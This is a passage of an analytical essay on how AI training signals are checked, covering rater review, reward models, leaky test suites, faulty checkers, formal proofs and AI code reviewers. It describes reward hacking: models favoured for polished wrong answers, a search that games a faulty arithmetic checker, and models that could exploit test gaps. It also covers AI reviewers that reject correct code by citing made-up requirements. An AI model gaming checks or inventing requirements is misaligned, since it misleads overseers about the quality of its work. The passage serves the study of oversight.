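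Selecting doubtful items for human review also misses errors in pairs that look easy to judge. If GPT-4o rates a polished wrong answer higher and the reward model has learned to reward polish, the reward model's scores for the two answers will be far apart, and the pair won't be selected as doubtful. Xu and colleagues do ask people about a few pairs with wide gaps, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. That is enough to reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task, but not scattered persuasive errors.

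Jain and colleagues' results show how many errors this can leave. They built an AI fact-checker, ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. When people judged the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%. On those sentences, people were right about 71.3% of the time and the AI about 60.5%.

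The AI had made about 111 mistakes on those 280 sentences. Its overall accuracy implies that it made about 125 more on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was higher, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. A random check of 200 of these high-confidence verdicts would include about 15 wrong ones, which would alert the company to the problem if the checkers could recognise the mistakes.

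### Giving better raters more weight

A company can also keep all its raters but trust some more than others. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each rater's skill while training a model on the labels, without using any gold labels. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

probability of the label = β × model's probability + (1 − β) / K

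β is the rater's skill, from 0 to 1, and K is the number of possible labels. Suppose the model gives a comment a 99% chance of being an attack, but a rater calls it harmless. With two possible labels and a β of 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of only 6%. With a β of 0.1, it gives 45%. Training looks for values that make the recorded labels probable, so it lowers the β of a rater who often disagrees with the model. A low β also reduces the influence of that rater's labels on the model.

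The researchers tried this on the Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues collected. They used only the 150 raters who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least, a much wider range of skill than a company would normally have among its raters.

| Method | Accuracy on personal attacks |
|---|---|
| Train on every label equally | 84.6% |
| Train on the majority vote | 84.9% |
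| Estimate raters' error rates first, then train | 91.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% |
| Train on gold labels | 96.3% |

REALM also scored 92.4% with only one label per comment, which is too few for majority voting. On a related task, labelling comments as toxic, neutral or healthy, majority voting did worse than using every label separately (66.6% compared with 70.8%). REALM made almost no difference when trained raters of similar quality labelled the emotions in Reddit comments.

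This helps a company with some careless raters, but persuasive errors are a different problem because the raters who miss them aren't guessing at random. REALM gives each rater a single skill score for a task, so a rater who catches every clumsy mistake but misses every polished one could score highly, and their wrong judgments about the polished ones would carry full weight. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reliability can vary with the type of question.

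The method can also favor bad raters over good ones. One simulation used everyday physics questions with two possible answers, each labeled by only one of three raters. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two were right 10% of the time, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training left the largest model with 26% accuracy, while REALM reached 76%. The model could probably answer many of the questions correctly before training, which would have helped it identify the good rater. But in a test with a smaller model and nine bad raters instead of two, REALM scored 43.6%, worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of estimating skill when there are only two possible labels, as there are when raters accept or reject an answer.

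A model that produced a persuasive error may lack the knowledge to recognise that the one rater who objects to it is right.

### More time

More time helps raters who could find an error but stop looking too soon. It helps much less when raters lack the knowledge to recognize the error. In GPQA, people from outside the field spent half an hour on each question and still got two-thirds wrong.

Experiments that give raters of AI outputs different time limits are hard to find, but *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) varied the time allowed for a related task. Its 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. They had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their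 decision. In a pilot, people without a time limit had taken about 20 minutes.

People given 30 minutes were generally better than those given 10 at judging which documents were relevant and trustworthy, and at telling true statements about them from false ones. The extra time also led to much better essays among people who started without a chatbot, but only modestly better ones among those who could use a chatbot from the start. When time was short, starting with the chatbot led to better essays.

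These participants judged documents and wrote essays, so the effect may differ in size for rating. But the result suggests that a buyer who pays for more time should also care how raters use it.

Access to evidence has similarly mixed effects. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool when searching for information with a chatbot, but some still relied on the chatbot too much. Some checked its answer by asking the same chatbot again. Opening more web pages from other sources didn't predict better accuracy. The study attributes this partly to people anchoring on the first answer they saw.

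Jain and colleagues compared ten ways of helping raters with sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made raters rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. The benefit faded as raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

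### When raters hurry or use AI

Some raters have less time than they need. The contractor who told Bianet about unpaid overruns was a communications specialist working for a leading AI lab. She said the project's workforce tripled around the time the client cut the time limit for each task. Her work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, and team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing guidelines.

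Capping the paid time for each review gives engineers an incentive to rush. If a client pays an engineer $120 an hour but allows only 20 minutes per program, each review earns $40. An engineer who spends 50 minutes on it earns $48 an hour, 60% less, though the client's records would still show a specialist at the full rate.

Raters can also save time by asking a chatbot. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media) that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for this. One contractor said it happened all the time. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared an apparent termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it removes anyone it catches. Cox gives no total for the dismissals, so the share of labels that came from AI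 is unknown.

Catching these raters is difficult. An internal document told the contractors who review other people's work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and were told not to reveal what made them suspicious. Reviewers have much less evidence when a rater only has to click on the better answer.

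AI use defeats the purpose of hiring several raters. If five people paste the same program into the same chatbot, their five labels may amount to one opinion. The labels will agree closely, so a method like REALM could rate the five people as highly skilled.

Another contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst, and doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too. Both behaviors are easier to deal with. REALM assumes that an unskilled rater labels at random, and someone who keeps choosing the worst answer will soon fail a few hidden items with gold labels.

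### Asking raters to explain their choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that raters will notice their mistakes if a buyer uses the extra time to make them justify each choice. Wu asked 50 crowd workers to choose the better chatbot answer in each of 20 pairs. For half of the pairs, he then showed them their chosen answer on a new page and asked for a reason. In four cases per person, he showed the rejected answer instead and told them they had chosen it.

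Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. One person had preferred an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the person praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet.

In 21% of the swapped cases, the explanation drew on the answer the person had rejected. In another 35%, it drew on the answer they had chosen, so they seemed to remember something about their choice even though they didn't object to the swap. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either answer. Explanations after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a supervisor couldn't spot them by length or writing time.

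A fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater had a good reason for the choice, but the experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are meaningless. The page showed only one answer, without its original position, and some people may have noticed the swaps but kept quiet. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of them, during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Real labelling software also doesn't secretly swap the answers.

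Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train reward models, to test how much damage unreliable labels do. Reversing 10% at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the model's scores for better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for a larger model. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing those on the clearest 30%. A reward model can therefore tolerate a fair number of scattered mistakes, but far fewer if they all fall on the same kind of item.

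### A rule for labelling-based fixes

A fix based on labelling should work if raters do better than chance at catching the errors that training will produce, and if the company can afford as many checks as it needs.

Raters beat chance if they approve correct answers more often than wrong ones or, when comparing two answers, pick the correct one more than half the time. A rater who approves 90% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones beats chance, although the company will need a stricter rule than a majority vote to use the labels well. Raters who approve 65% of both provide no information, no matter how many of them the company pools.

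The average over all errors can be misleading. In the earlier worked example, raters rejected most wrong answers at the start but approved 70% of the polished ones. Training then made polished wrong answers more common.

A company can estimate in advance how often its raters will approve wrong outputs. It takes outputs from a partly trained model, pays for a slow and thorough check of a few hundred, and slips the wrong ones into raters' ordinary work. With 100 wrong outputs, the estimate is accurate to within about ten percentage points. The company has to repeat the test as training continues, because the model's errors change.

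The second condition depends on the cost of each item. At the prices given at the start, having three lay raters judge 10,000 possible insults costs $2,700 before overhead. Having three engineers spend fifty minutes each on 10,000 programs costs $3 million. Sending the engineers only the most doubtful 6% of programs would cut the cost to $180,000, but might leave out a program as tidy as the one for booking rooms.

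## Checks that do not rest on a rater's unaided judgment

Three engineers who each spend fifty minutes reading the booking program cost $300 and may still miss the bug. An automated test can expose it in a fraction of a second by booking the room from 11 to 12, then requesting it from 9 to 5 and checking whether the program accepts. Running code costs much less than paying people to read it, which is a serious objection to comparing tasks by what raters cost. If software can check the work, models can keep getting better at programming without better or cheaper raters.

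In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) proposes having the AI prove that its code is correct instead of asking people to review it. It wouldn't matter if the AI wrote a nonsensical proof, because a proof checker would reject it and the AI would have to try again.

Much of this is right, but somebody still has to decide what the computer should check.

### Training on test results

Companies already train models on automatic checks, a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A typical version has four steps:

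1. Engineers collect tasks, each with a set of tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at a task, for example eight.
3. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two that passed score 0.75 above the average and the six that failed score 0.25 below it, so training favours programs like the two that passed. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that group.

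No rater or reward model takes part, so tidy comments and a reassuring explanation earn nothing.

Writing good tests is expert work, but the company pays for it only once. Suppose an engineer on $120 an hour spends two hours writing tests for the booking task, and the model makes 800 attempts at it during training. The tests cost $240, or 30 cents per attempt, plus a little computing time. Having three engineers read every attempt would cost $240,000.

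But if the engineer doesn't think to test a request that surrounds an existing booking, the tests will miss that bug in every attempt that contains it. Some of a hurried rater's mistakes are random, so they can average out in training, unlike the errors from a gap in the tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which, for this reason, training tolerated up to 15% random errors in the reward with little loss.

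### Tests that accept wrong programs

Tests often miss faults. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan of two public collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. METR's maintainers also found faults in code changes that had passed the tests.

In July 2026, Zhang tested what happens when models train on tests that let some wrong programs pass. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analyses in advance. The tasks were short Python problems from a benchmark called MBPP, which has about three tests per task. A later project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 automatically generated tests for each. Zhang trained a small model on 250 of the tasks, rewarding programs that passed the original tests, then trained another copy with rewards for passing the MBPP+ tests instead. Zhang trained each version five times.

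Before training the model, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it. On 77 tasks, which Zhang classed as leaky, some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. When the model then trained on the original tests, 45.9% of the programs that earned a reward on leaky tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. These are shares of the approved programs, so they aren't false approval rates.

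The extra tests have faults too, so a program that fails one may still be correct. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them, using written rules that a person had approved. The code was wrong in 1,342 cases, or 47.57%. In most of the others, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used an input the task didn't allow, expected a different convention or hit a time limit.

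That percentage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the cases come from the same tasks. It was 68.84% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang found more reasons to excuse programs. Even with a hundred tests per task, establishing which programs were wrong required human judgment.

The leaky tests did little measurable damage to the model. On tasks it hadn't trained on, the version trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the true gap was probably no more than 0.75 points. False approvals didn't become more common during training either.

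One reason is that a correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward when both pass, so training doesn't favour either. All the reward went to suspect code only in groups where every passing attempt failed the extra tests, about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. The untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs for most of the persistent errors, so training with the leaky tests seems to have left old mistakes uncorrected without adding new ones.

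This is more reassuring than the programming experiment on misled raters, but that experiment used a larger model and based its reward on only the two easiest tests. Zhang's models had about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. A more capable model trained for longer might learn to exploit the gaps.

A task's leakiness in the 16 samples taken before training also predicted its share of false approvals during training, with a correlation of 0.80. A company could use the same audit to decide which tests to repair, if it has a stricter set to compare them with.

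### Attacking the checker before training

Another way to find gaps is to attack the checker. Programmers have long used fuzzing, feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers to see which ones a checker would accept.

Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for three kinds of output, along with a stricter version of each. One kind was tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software, such as a calendar.

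| Output | Example of a fault | False approval rate, faulty checker | False approval rate, strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | Takes the first number it finds as the answer | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | Ignores whether the values are right | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | Accepts printed text instead of a returned result | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the faults, so these rates don't show how bad checkers usually are, but small repairs reduced them sharply. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false approvals of arithmetic from 83% to 23%. For programs, no longer accepting printed text cut false approvals from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests eliminated the rest.

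Ray tested the arithmetic checker with a simple search that chose answers from a fixed set of templates. In 94 of 100 trials, the search needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the checker accepted, and it never needed more than four. When Ray repeatedly kept and varied the highest-scoring templates, the average reward from the faulty checker reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers passed the strict checker. Using the strict checker as the reward raised that share to 76%.

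However, Ray warns that a checker that is too strict may reject correct answers in an unexpected format. A public checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A checker built on SymPy, a mathematics library, accepted none of the 60, but it could interpret only 76% of all the answers tested, compared with 90% for math-verify.

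### A proof that nobody has read

A formal proof can cover every input, while tests cover only the inputs tried. The proof's author writes each step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

In November 2026, this kind of check settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 24 years of full-time work to read once at ten seconds a line.

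The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in a statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces. Two independent checkers accepted the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Some of these checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

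People still had to check that the statement Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a different complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and two programs confirmed that the statements matched. The experts only had to read a definition, and the computer could check the 17 million lines.

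The certificate shows that the theorem is true, but not why. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands the proof yet.

### Proofs about software

Proving software correct used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and the project took a few weeks.

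EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how researchers took the libraries' existing fuzz tests and turned the expected result of each into a property to prove. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a simplified model of Linux and one type of chip, and they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

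The booking program could pass a check like this, because it doesn't crash when it double-books a room. To rule out that bug, someone would have to write down the property that matters. For any two accepted bookings of the same room, A and B:

A ends by the time B starts, or B ends by the time A starts

A proof of this property would cover the request from 9 to 5 even if nobody had thought of that request. But a program that rejects every booking also has the property, so a second property must require the program to accept any request for a free slot. Neither property covers what should happen when someone cancels or books from another time zone.

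Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that, for software in general, someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it, and designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. Still, reviewing two short properties is much less work than reviewing forty lines of code, and the properties remain useful when the model rewrites the program.

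### AI reviewers

Much software has neither thorough tests nor a written specification. An AI reviewer can guess from the code what the software was meant to do, but the guess may be wrong.

OpenAI's reviewer, the successor to CriticGPT, adds comments to proposed changes, and someone has to confirm each one. The formula from Trębacz and colleagues, described earlier, weighs the value of a comment against that cost. Rearranging it shows that a comment is worth making if its chance of being right is more than:

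(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (saving + cost of a false alarm)

With the earlier figures of $30 to check a comment, $10 for a false alarm and $100 saved by catching a bug, a comment is worth an engineer's time if it has more than a 36% chance (40/110) of being right. For a bug that would cost $1,000, the threshold drops to 4%.

OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A checker that scores attempts during training can be more sensitive, since no engineer has to confirm its findings. Leaving out the $30 lowers the threshold in the first example to 9%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both jobs could make it bad at both.

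The same underlying model writes and reviews OpenAI's code, so the reviewer may miss the same bugs as the writer. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by AI, compared with 53% on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is still about as effective on AI-written code. But these percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't account for bugs that both the writer and the reviewer missed.

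AI reviewers can also reject good code. In March 2026, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide whether each program met its description without running it. These are the results for three commercial models on the MBPP tasks:

| Model | Correct programs rejected, yes-or-no answer | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix | False approval rate, yes-or-no answer |
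|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% |

Asking the models to explain and repair any fault made them reject more of the correct programs. Of the wrong rejections that came with a reason, 48% cited an error in the program's logic, often without an input that would show the problem, and another 14% cited a made-up requirement. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original program and the model's repaired version before accepting a rejection, so that the decision again depends on an automatic check.

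The false approval rates are far below the 51% for programmers judging assertions, though the tasks differed. A company that used these verdicts as rewards would approve few faulty programs but penalise at least a third of the correct ones.

Newer models are much better at finding bugs, particularly when they can test possible bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in open-source software, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A model got credit only if it supplied an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently, so nobody had to judge whether its explanation sounded right. Some models recalled older bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recognised.

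In the same test, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs when it had only the code, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule the code was supposed to follow.

A previously unknown bug has no repaired version for comparison, so people often have to confirm what the reviewer reports, which can create a backlog. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 projects, and that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May 2026. Reviewing the other 21,119 would cost about $2.1 million if an engineer paid $120 an hour spent fifty minutes on each.

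Of the flaws the firms reviewed, 90.8% were real, but the firms probably didn't receive a random sample. The model was less reliable at judging how serious the flaws were. Among the 27 with independent ratings, it overstated the seriousness of 13 and understated that of one, partly because a flaw's danger depends on how people set up the software, which is hard to tell from the code.

### Outputs with neither a test nor a trusted reviewer

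Offensive text has no test suite, but lay raters can judge it for a few cents, so it hardly needs one. The hardest outputs to evaluate are those that are expensive for people to judge and have no good automatic substitute for human judgment.

SAFE did badly on research claims where the studies conflict. Huang and colleagues' own checker did better, but specialists still had to settle the cases where its results differed from the existing labels.

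Research proposals are even harder to check, because neither the experts nor the models in TASTE judged them reliably, and a company can't carry out thousands of proposals to see which ones work.

No test can show whether maintainers will find a program easy to change next year, or whether the user described the wrong problem.

A program can look up the court cases in the memo about the supplier, and an AI reviewer might notice the clause limiting damages. Neither can settle whether the manufacturer should sue. RLHS would need a real or simulated outcome that someone had reason to trust.
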